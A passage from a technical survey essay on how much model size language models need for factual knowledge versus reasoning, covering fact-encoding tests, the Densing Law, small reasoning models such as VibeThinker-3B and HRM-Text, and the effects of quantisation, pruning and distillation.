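OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation on each answer, mostly scored only slightly higher than the standard versions. The gain was 1.2 points for GPT-5, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 0.9 for GPT-5.5. On Li's fitted line, gains of that size correspond to making a model about 10 to 20% larger. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points above GPT-5.4, but Li draws no strong conclusion from that because the measurement is imprecise.

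### Why one test finds nearly everything and another finds gaps

Frontier models encode nearly all the facts in the WikiProfile test. On Li's test, even the best models correctly answer only 22 to 28% of the tier 7 questions, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. The two tests sample different facts, so both results can be right.

Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data. If, as a simplification, language models learned facts in order of frequency, a model that held the 10 billion most common facts would score 100% on a sample from the top billion and 0% on a sample from ranks 10 to 100 billion.

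The facts that WikiProfile counts as rare may not be very rare, because the study measures rarity by page views. An unpopular page can contain a fact that appears all over the web, and a popular page can contain one that few people repeat. People mention a famous bridge far more often than the year it opened, for example. For places and institutions with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study answered 73% of the questions about names but only 47% of those about founding years.

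*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026) covers more obscure facts. It tested five open models of 8 billion to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. It classed a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were right. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Letting Gemma 4 12B think before answering raised the share of facts it knew reliably from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

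Aijaz and colleagues argue that the weights lack these facts. For at least 91% of the unknown facts, the models never gave a right answer in eight tries. The unknown facts were also largely the same for models from different developers, as expected if the facts were scarce in everyone's training data. But a model could also fail eight times on a fact it stores but can't recall, and Aijaz and colleagues did not run a passage test. None of the five models was at the frontier. Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23% even of WikiProfile's well-covered facts.

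Models hold some facts from outside Wikipedia. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked a sample of 1,000 encyclopedia articles that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory, including 433 on subjects with no Wikipedia page. For the 311 of those 433 with usable evidence on the web, the checkers confirmed 58% of the claims, could not verify 42%, and found almost none to be false. But the model chose its own subjects, so the result does not measure how many facts the model lacks.

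The missing experiment is a passage test on facts from rarer sources, such as Li's museums and small towns or the company register that Lu and colleagues used. Researchers would give a frontier model the source text up to the answer and see whether it could finish the sentence. They would also need a control, perhaps the same passages with invented names, to measure how often the model could guess a founding year from the surrounding text.

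If the model could finish the passages but not answer questions about them, better recall would recover many of these facts without more weights. If it could not finish them, it would need more exposures or more weights. Training it further on the same passages would help show which it needs, since a model with spare capacity should learn them without losing other facts. The test would be cheap by the field's standards, as profiling one frontier model on WikiProfile cost about $500.

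## How many parameters reasoning needs

There is no agreed number of bits for proving a theorem or writing a program. Allen-Zhu and Li could count the bits in their synthetic biographies because a program had picked every birthday and employer at random, but skills can't be generated that way. The length of a skill's description doesn't give its size either. Long division can be explained in a paragraph, but a network may need far more storage than that to carry it out reliably.

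To put an upper bound on how many parameters a skill needs, researchers look for the smallest model that reaches a given score. If a model with 3 billion parameters solves a set of problems, and each parameter stores 2 to 4 bits, then the skill takes up at most 6 to 12 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That total also includes the model's English and everything else it has learned. The bound can fall whenever someone trains a smaller model that does as well. Nobody knows the minimum for a skill, although the minimum for storing random facts can be calculated.

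### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines the capability density of a large language model (LLM) as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

To turn scores into sizes, they trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, for several different lengths of time. Most of these models did no better than guessing on real tests, so Xiao and colleagues measured how improbable each one found the correct worked answer, given the question. This is the loss, and they fitted it with

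loss = a N^(−α) + b D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then used stronger models, from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to test score. Running both curves backwards converts a score into a loss and the loss into a number of parameters, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

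The paper applied this method to 29 open base models (models with no training after pretraining) on five benchmarks: MMLU, one set of hard logic tasks, one of competition mathematics problems and two of short programming tasks. Meta's first Llama, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. A line fitted to the natural logarithm of the record densities rose by 0.0073 a day, so the record density doubled every 95 days. The paper's headline doubling time of 3.3 months comes from a slightly lower slope.

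The line follows only the models that set density records, and an average new model can be well below it. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was one of the best open models of its time but not one of the densest.

Part of the rise comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues credit much of it to more and cleaner data. Meta, for example, trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The paper's formula compares every model with reference models trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on fifteen times as much text looks denser even if nothing else about it has improved. Longer training does make small models better, but developers cannot keep increasing their training text at that pace.

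The formula also becomes unstable for strong models. A reference model of unlimited size, trained on a trillion tokens, would still have a loss of b D^(−β). As a real model's loss approaches that value, its effective size approaches infinity. If α were 0.25, for example, halving the remaining gap would multiply the effective size by 16. A few points gained from leaked test questions could then look like a large gain in density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models train on material close to the benchmarks, that they used only five benchmarks, and that the formula leaves out computation at answer time.

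The later journal version, which was on the cover of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, uses more models. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that it covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and finds that density doubled about every 3.5 months.

Evidence on the pace since then is patchier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests, gave MiniCPM5-2B, a model with 2.6 billion parameters released in September 2026, an overall score of 15. It estimated the same score for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is 3.5 times the size and belongs to a family that appeared about six and a half months earlier, in February. That works out to the number of parameters needed for a given score halving every 3.6 months. In May, a model with 1 billion parameters passed the best open one with 2 billion, according to Artificial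 Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026).

Both comparisons fit the published rate, but they cover only two pairs of models, and the winning models come from OpenBMB, a group founded by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The Densing Law was also written by researchers at Tsinghua and ModelBest. AIMultiple, an analyst firm, estimates slower growth. Its "intelligence density" index rose 362% in 2025 and 105% in 2026. That index divides scores by a mixture of active parameters, training compute and price, and it switched to harder tests along the way, so it is weak evidence about size alone.

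Counting active parameters instead of the total can also change how models compare in size. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mentions that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor 15 times its size on every coding benchmark. The predecessor was presumably the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which uses only 17 billion parameters per token. If so, the newer model takes much less storage but does more arithmetic on each token. The total is the better measure for facts, but nobody has settled which count matters more for skills.

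### VibeThinker-3B

The strongest case for small reasoning models came in June 2026 from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a dense model with 3 billion parameters that matches models hundreds of times larger on competition mathematics. They started from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the network's design is ordinary, so the later training deserves the attention.

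Xu and colleagues started with problems whose answers a program can check and wrote many variations on them. Stronger "teacher" models solved each problem several times, and the researchers took the majority answer as correct for each new problem. They then trained the small model on the teachers' complete solutions, including different solutions to the same problem. The model made five passes over all of these solutions, then two more over only the long solutions to problems that an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter version had got wrong in at least six of eight tries.

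Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model tried each problem several times and earned a reward when a checker accepted the answer. Problems it solved about half the time counted most, because a problem it always or never solves teaches it little. A further stage gave larger rewards to shorter correct solutions. Xu and colleagues then retrained the model on its own best solutions from each stage and finished by training it to follow instructions.

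| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 olympiad-level problems) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming contests) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
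| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek V3.2 has 224 times as many parameters as VibeThinker, yet they score within two points of each other on three of the five tests. DeepSeek is well ahead on OJBench, so VibeThinker does not match it on the hardest programming contests. On GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker trails every model in Xu and colleagues' top-tier comparison by about 10 to 22 points. Making 32 attempts at each question and checking the main claims in each attempt raised its score from 70.2 to 72.9.

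### Compression and coverage

Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They suggest that reasoning with checkable answers relies on a small set of reusable operations, such as searching, testing a candidate against the conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. Training can compress these into a compact core. Knowledge can't be compressed this way, because answering open-ended questions requires coverage of many separate facts and concepts, and each takes up room.

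Li similarly divides a model's weights into shares for facts, procedures and language. Li also attributes the rising density on reasoning tests to better use of the procedural and language shares, since the number of facts stored per parameter has barely increased. Neither team has measured those shares inside a model.

VibeThinker's scores support the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. Its weak result on GPQA Diamond may not be due to its size, since Qwen3.5-4B scores six points higher with a third more parameters. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9, almost level with DeepSeek V3.2, while GPT-OSS-20B scores 71.5. Training explains some of these differences. VibeThinker's developers started from a model specialised in programming and trained it mostly to reason. The evidence that knowledge needs coverage comes from the capacity experiments and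 Li's test of obscure facts.

### HRM-Text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Sapient Intelligence and MIT, took a different approach to building a small reasoning model. In *HRM-Text*, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 40 billion unique tokens, where comparable models use trillions. Training took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,500.

The model is recurrent, meaning it runs the same weights several times for each token. It has a fast module and a slow one, each with half the weights. In each of two cycles, the fast module runs three times and the slow one once, for a total of eight steps per token. This takes about four times the arithmetic of a single pass through the weights but no extra storage. Unlike in ordinary pretraining, the training data consists only of questions or instructions with their answers, and the model learns to predict only the answers.

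| Model | Parameters | Training tokens, with repeats | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 56.2 | 84.5 | 60.7 |
| Plain transformer, same method and training compute | 1 billion | 170 billion | 48.4 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 48.0 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 34.2 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 40.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |

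HRM-Text leads on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems), while Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 lead on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact model can learn to reason without memorising as many facts as usual, and they suggest pairing such models with an outside store of knowledge.

The plain transformer in the second row weakens that interpretation. The recurrent design scored 7.8 points higher than it on MATH and 7.6 higher on MMLU. If recurrence improved reasoning specifically, the gain on MMLU should have been smaller, although MMLU also tests reasoning and its questions are multiple-choice. Most of HRM-Text's lead on mathematics comes from its training material and method, since the plain transformer already matches Llama 3.2 there. That material includes FLAN, a collection of language datasets converted into questions and answers, so HRM-Text was trained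 on material very similar to its tests. The Qwen model, by contrast, presumably ran without extended thinking, because a larger model in its family scores 84 on AIME26, a harder exam than MATH.

HRM-Text therefore shows that one billion weights and little text are enough for decent school mathematics. It does not come near VibeThinker's level.

### Noise, leaks and proofs

Small differences on these tests mean little. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, notes that AIME has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points. Two runs of the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which removes most of the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. They also took competing models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, where the test conditions may differ.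 The review adds that some gains on Alibaba's Qwen models don't appear on Llama or Olmo models, because they come from Qwen's pretraining and not from the method under test. VibeThinker is built on a Qwen model, so its result would be more convincing if it were replicated on another base model.

Leaked test questions are another concern. Xu and colleagues removed training samples that shared runs of words with test questions, but this filter can miss reworded problems. Their better check used LeetCode programming contests from late April to the end of May 2026, after training had finished, so VibeThinker can't have memorised the solutions. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the attempts covered only 32 problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed every one, so the contests were too easy to rank the best models.

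A more basic objection is that these tests are narrow. Every question asks for a short answer or a program that a computer can check, and solving it takes almost nothing beyond the question itself and a standard syllabus. Proofs are a harder test, because a grader reads every step. In December 2026 ModelBest released MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has 15 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion per token. Sina Tech's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026) reports that two mathematicians marked its proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 32 out of 42, above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. On a separate benchmark of proofs it scored 64.1, while the best of ten other models, some with about 30 billion parameters, scored 35.8. Part of the result comes from extra computation, because the model looks for the weak step in its proof, repairs it and checks again.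 These results suggest that a model small enough to fit on a phone can write proofs as well as find short answers.

### What size adds when no facts are involved

If reasoning fitted into a small core, extra parameters should not improve performance on tasks that need no knowledge. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models from one DeepSeek family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding up a list of small numbers, checking whether brackets match, checking whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The researchers gave the models increasingly long problems, with 100 at each length.

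Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length. In the addition task, leaving out a small floor,

chance of success ≈ e^(−n/ν)

where n is how many numbers the model has to add and ν is the length at which the chance has dropped to about 37%. The smallest model had a ν of 26 and the largest 364. Across the family, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so a model ten times larger could handle lists about five times longer. Larger models did not get there with shorter answers.

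All five models can add. The fit's exponential shape suggests a roughly constant chance of a slip for each extra number, about 3.7% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. If so, larger models are more reliable at a method that even the smallest one has. The gains shrink relative to the parameters added, but the fit shows no sign of a ceiling.

These models had broadly the same training recipe, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. VibeThinker, a small model with a better recipe, scored 76.4 on IMO-AnswerBench, while a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 60.8. Better training can therefore make up for a large difference in size, at least on problems short enough for a small model to finish without a mistake.

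### Long tasks

Software engineering and research take many steps and need knowledge of particular tools and fields. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the task succeeds 22% of the time. Small models have been improving quickly on short tasks, but their results on longer ones are mixed.

OpenBMB compared MiniCPM5-2B with larger models on 34 tests. It averaged 53.9, against 51.1 for its closest rival, Qwen3.5-4B, but eWEEK's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (2026) notes that it lost on 14 of them. *OpenBMB releases MiniCPM5-2B*, a review by the consultancy DataNorth, lists some of the losses. MiniCPM5-2B scored 8.6 to Qwen's 25.8 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, and 14.4 to 28.2 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests changes to real software. It also scored lower on knowledge, with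 70.2 to 77.1 on GPQA Diamond.

The independent tests by Artificial Analysis show the same split. MiniCPM5-2B matched Qwen3.5 9B overall, but it passed only 9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with the larger model's 29%, and correctly answered 8% of a set of factual questions, compared with the larger model's 16%. MiniCPM5-2B scored zero on CritPt, a collection of research-level physics problems.

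It did much better on office work. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' output on real work tasks with a human baseline set at 1,000 points, it scored 831, while an IBM model with 8 billion parameters scored 647. If the scale follows the usual Elo formula from chess, it would beat the human baseline 27% of the time. A model this small can therefore handle some long tasks.

Similarly, the larger ModelBest release can win a gold medal in mathematics and still score low on a broad mix of work. In a December 2026 article, Artificial Analysis gives it 11 on a composite index of many kinds of task, compared with 14 for a model with 36 billion parameters. The firm revises the index, so the 11 is not comparable with the earlier 15.

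DataNorth attributes the losses on long tasks to difficulty in holding a plan together over dozens of steps. Missing knowledge explains them equally well, because command-line work requires familiarity with many programs and their options. If a small model lacks knowledge, giving it the manuals should close much of the gap on Terminal-Bench. If it loses track of its plan too often, manuals will help little, and it will need better training, more checking or more parameters.

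### Where the small models' skills come from

VibeThinker learned from solutions written by stronger models, which also supplied the answers to many of its training problems. Xu and colleagues describe these models only as "strong teacher models", so readers cannot tell how large they were or whether VibeThinker surpassed them. Much of HRM-Text's mathematics material consists of synthetic solutions. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B combines 22 specialised models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

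This dependence on larger models limits what small models can show about the third premise of the argument for a ceiling, that frontier gains depend on storing more. They show that a skill can need very few parameters once some model has it, but not that a small model could have acquired the skill first. Reinforcement learning may allow that, since the reward comes from a checker and not from a teacher, but VibeThinker went through it only after training on its teachers' solutions. A fair test would train a small model on problems and checkers alone, with no solutions from larger models at any stage, and compare it with VibeThinker at the same size.

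## Shrinking trained models: quantisation, pruning and distillation

Developers can also make a small model by shrinking a large one. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole layers, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the large one. A model's performance after shrinking is a clue to how much of its weights' storage capacity it was using. If it gives the same answers with half the bits, the removed bits contributed little on the questions tested.

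### Rounding the weights

Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7. At 4 bits each weight can take one of 16 values, so quantisation rounds it to the nearest of −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. The file then needs only a 4-bit number for each weight and one scale, here 0.1, for the whole group. Rounding changes a weight by at most 0.11 at 3 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.003 at 8 bits. Better methods also compensate for some of the rounding error. GPTQ, a widely used one, rounds the weights in stages and adjusts those not yet rounded so that each layer's output on a sample of text changes as little as possible.

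In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used a GPTQ package to quantise models that they had trained to store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left about a third of it, or 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits is enough space for 2 bits of facts, but training had not stored them in a form that such coarse rounding preserves. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be trained with the rounding already in place.

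Ordinary models lose little from the same treatment. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with versions shrunk by several methods. After GPTQ quantisation to 4 bits, LLaMA kept 99.9% of its average score on knowledge tests such as MMLU, and Qwen kept 99.1%.

If LLaMA had been as full as the laboratory models, rounding its weights should have erased about two thirds of its facts. Spare capacity would explain why it didn't. A model that stores well under 2 bits per parameter can store each fact with a wide margin, so the right answer still ranks first after every weight shifts slightly. This is plausible because models in the experiments on exposure and junk text stored far less than they could hold. If developers filled the spare capacity with more facts, the models would probably tolerate rounding less well.

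The tests may also miss the damage, since MMLU covers textbook material that a model has seen many times. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a broad exam with scores on questions about particular real and fictional people, using six models and their compressed versions. The compressed models usually kept more of their broad knowledge than of their knowledge about particular people. The gap was modest after 4-bit quantisation and wider after pruning. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that aggressively quantised small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. Average prediction error can hide this loss, because common words dominate the average.

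Both explanations could be partly right. Running Li's questions, which span seven tiers of obscurity, on 16-bit and 4-bit copies of the same model would help to separate them. Even the obscure facts should survive in the 4-bit copy if the weights have spare room, whereas losses should grow with obscurity if rare facts are stored thinly.

Error rises abruptly when weights are rounded to fewer than 4 bits. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded Pythia models, a family of open research models, to various precisions. They then measured how low a probability each model gave the correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and multi-step question answering. With one scale per output channel, rounding added a large error at 3 bits and a small one from 4 bits up. At 3 bits the error also grew with the number of weights sharing a scale,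 but at 4 and 5 bits this number hardly mattered. This looks more like a threshold than a gradual loss, and simple rounding was enough to produce it.

### Removing weights

Pruning methods try to remove the weights that matter least. Wanda, a common method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the signals that pass through it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT looks for a set of remaining weights that reproduces each layer's original output as closely as possible. Both methods need a calibration sample, a small amount of text run through the model to measure these signals.

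Von Rad and colleagues used both methods to set half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B to zero. They then averaged the share of its original score that the model kept on each test, separately for multiple-choice knowledge tests and for three reasoning tests.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B after | Knowledge scores kept | Reasoning scores kept | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 100% | 76.8 |
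| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 99.8% | 87.4% | 73.3 |
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 99.9% | 81.2% | 71.6 |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 85.5% | 47.5% | 36.9 |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 83.7% | 40.2% | 19.5 |

Qwen-2.5-7B lost less performance. After pruning with Wanda, it kept 90% of its knowledge scores and 79% of its reasoning scores, a much smaller gap.

Quantisation did less harm than pruning and saved more space. The 4-bit versions of LLaMA took up 5.4 GB on disk instead of 15 GB. The pruned versions still took up 15 GB, because the file stored the zeroed weights like any others.

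Cheng and colleagues found that pruning has no threshold like the one at 4 bits. For mathematics and programming, the added error on Pythia models followed

added error ≈ A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

where d is the share of weights that remain, A is the added error after removing 30% of the weights, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. A depends on the model, but one value of γ per skill served for all the models in the fit. The error rose steeply once fewer than 80% of the weights were left. Question answering followed no common curve, and light pruning sometimes improved it.

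### Why reasoning suffers most

Pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda leaves about 4 billion nonzero weights, a billion more than in VibeThinker-3B, which matches much larger models on competition mathematics. Yet the pruned model fails four out of five school word problems, so a shortage of weights can't be the cause.

Training arranged VibeThinker's 3 billion weights to work together. Pruning deletes some parts of a network that depend on one another, without further training to let the rest adjust. Allen-Zhu and Li found similarly that removing the last layer from a model filled close to capacity with facts could lose much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare this to a safe with combination locks.

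More training repairs part of the damage. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by cutting LLaMA-3.1-8B to about 4 billion parameters and training the smaller models to imitate the original. A version with narrower layers kept 95% of the original's knowledge scores and 61% of its reasoning scores, and solved 51.6% of the word problems. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that this training took about 120 hours on a large cluster, whereas pruning with Wanda took 41 seconds.

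Small losses in accuracy also compound over long answers. If a word problem takes ten steps and every one has to be right, LLaMA's original score of 76.8% corresponds to 97.4% accuracy on each step, and its score of 19.5% after Wanda corresponds to 84.9%. Each step is only 13% less likely to succeed. A one-step question would also lose about 13% of its score, which is close to the 16% that LLaMA lost on the knowledge tests. The same amount of damage could therefore produce both columns of the table.

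The knowledge tests are also more forgiving because they are multiple-choice. The model only has to recognise the right answer, which it can sometimes do when it can't recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found with reverse questions. Guessing also raises the scores. After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 61.4 to 40.6. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25. LLaMA therefore kept 43% of its points above chance, compared with about two thirds of its total score.

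The calibration sample also affects how well a pruned model performs. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use general web text, so they keep the weights that matter most for processing it. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, LLaMA pruned with SparseGPT solved 55% of the word problems, up from 36.9%. This recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to pruning, though the new sample included GSM8K, the set of problems the model was tested on.

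The order can change with other tests and methods. In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compressed Mistral-7B by halving the number of independent directions in which its layers carry information. Its score fell from 54.1 to 42.8 on LAMA, a test in which the model fills in a missing fact, and from 49.8 to 41.2 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, which is a slightly smaller proportional loss. For comparison, they removed the smallest weights instead, which lowered Mistral's scores on LAMA, BBH and MMLU by 28 to 29% each.

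Cheng and colleagues also found no fixed order in which abilities suffered across twelve public models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Sometimes mathematics suffered most, sometimes programming or question answering, and the size of the loss varied a hundredfold between models at the same setting. They measured average error per token, which does not capture how mistakes build up over a long solution. This may partly explain why reasoning does not stand out in their results as it does in von Rad and colleagues' scores.

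### Do larger models have more to spare?

Large models generally tolerate compression better than small ones on benchmarks, as expected if they have more unused capacity. Von Rad and colleagues found that after pruning, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6 to 25% of their original GSM8K scores, while larger models usually kept more.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* by looking inside the network. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads, small units within the attention layers, find the right name in the sentence and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues switched off some of these heads and measured how far the rest of the network compensated.

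When removing attention heads took 0.5 points from the right name's lead over the wrong one, the other components of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model made up for the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead at the output still fell by 0.38 points. This is partly because small models have heads that lower the score of a name the network already scores highly. When that score drops, these heads lower it by less. Large models rely on such heads much less. Rounding the original heads to 4 bits instead of removing them gave the same trend.

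The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues damaged every model by the same amount, whereas ordinary compression may damage large models less. Their task also tests copying a name from the prompt, which requires no stored fact. The result shows that tolerance of compression depends partly on how a network responds to damage, so this tolerance is only a rough guide to how much more the weights could store.

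### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model's only target is the token that actually came next. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model also supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. After "The largest city in Australia is", a teacher might give 92% to Sydney, 7% to Melbourne and almost nothing to Perth. The smaller "student" learns both the answer and which alternatives are plausible, so it gets more information from each token of text.

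The usual error formula combines the two sources:

error = (1 − α) × [error on the actual next token] + α × Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S is the student's. The sum over the whole vocabulary is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The weight α runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (imitation alone). A simpler form of distillation trains the student on text the teacher generated, as VibeThinker's developers did.

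*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts the student's final error from its number of parameters, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's error. A student with unlimited parameters and text would perform exactly as well as its teacher. For a real student, a better teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher changes with how much training the student gets, so the gap depends on more than size.

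Distillation also depends on how much distinct text the student model sees. Cheng and colleagues trained three small Gemma models on answers from a commercial model, using about 200,000 training tokens in each run. When the models went over the same small set of answers about twelve times, their error on question answering rose, most in the largest model. With nine times as much distinct text and the same amount of training, all three improved.

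### What a student gains from its teacher

A student has only its own weights, so it cannot store all the knowledge in a teacher several times its size. It might still learn more than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students of 1 billion parameters and teachers of up to 13 billion.

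Students trained with a teacher from the start, on 100 billion tokens of text, could beat the same model trained without one on both reasoning and facts. The result changed when the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and the teacher was used only in mid-training, a later stage with a smaller, better selection of text. The table shows students with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, right after mid-training and after the final training that turns a model into an assistant.

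| 1-billion-parameter student | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training, no teacher | 40.4 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| After mid-training, distilled | 57.8 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| After final training, no teacher | 67.0 | 53.3 | 21.6 | 7.5 |
| After final training, distilled | 76.2 | 51.9 | 22.2 | 8.1 |

Distillation greatly improved scores on GSM8K, a test of reasoning on math word problems, but barely improved them on the other three benchmarks, which test facts. The gain was at most 0.6 points on SimpleQA, the closest of the three to a test of rare facts.

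He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's confidence. Teachers are more confident about the next token in mathematics than in general web text, and students first learn the facts on which the teacher is confident. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the teacher's most confident fifth, but only 5% of those in its least confident fifth. The facts still missing were therefore mostly ones where the teacher spread its probability over many answers, so imitating it pulled the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as the text alone would have.

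Using the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it was most confident, and the actual text everywhere else, gave better results. After the final training, this student scored 79.8 on GSM8K and 53.6, 22.7 and 8.2 on the three tests of facts. It scored slightly higher than the student without a teacher on all four tests, but the gains on facts were still around a point or less.

Tang and Yang (2026) showed in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that a student can fail to learn facts even when it has ample room for them. They made artificial facts from random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. Students of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters knew 20 of the tables, and their teachers knew five more. Those five tables contain about 1,700 bits, a negligible amount for models of that size.

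Tang and Yang used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities at each token. After training, the students correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about the new tables. A second group of students learned from teachers that had learned a new way of combining results from tables the students already knew. These students solved 79% of problems with structures that neither they nor their teachers had trained on, compared with under 1% when the teacher lacked the skill.

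The cause was the error formula. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's, so a right answer that the student gives a one-in-a-thousand chance has almost no influence on the training. With the forward KL divergence, which uses the teacher's probability, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for one student and from 33% to 94% for another. So Tang and Yang's title holds for the standard recipe but not for on-policy distillation in general.

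A similar contrast appeared with real questions. A teacher model trained on 809 questions about events of 2026 answered 85% of them correctly, but its student went from 11% to 10% on the same questions. A student with a mathematics teacher improved from 17% to 24% on 201 competition problems, a gain of only 13 problems.

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) finds that distillation helps most when training examples are scarce. With 150,000 examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better with ordinary training than with distillation, although distilling from a stronger teacher with knowledge beyond those examples still brought clear gains.

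### Forty-one years of quiz questions

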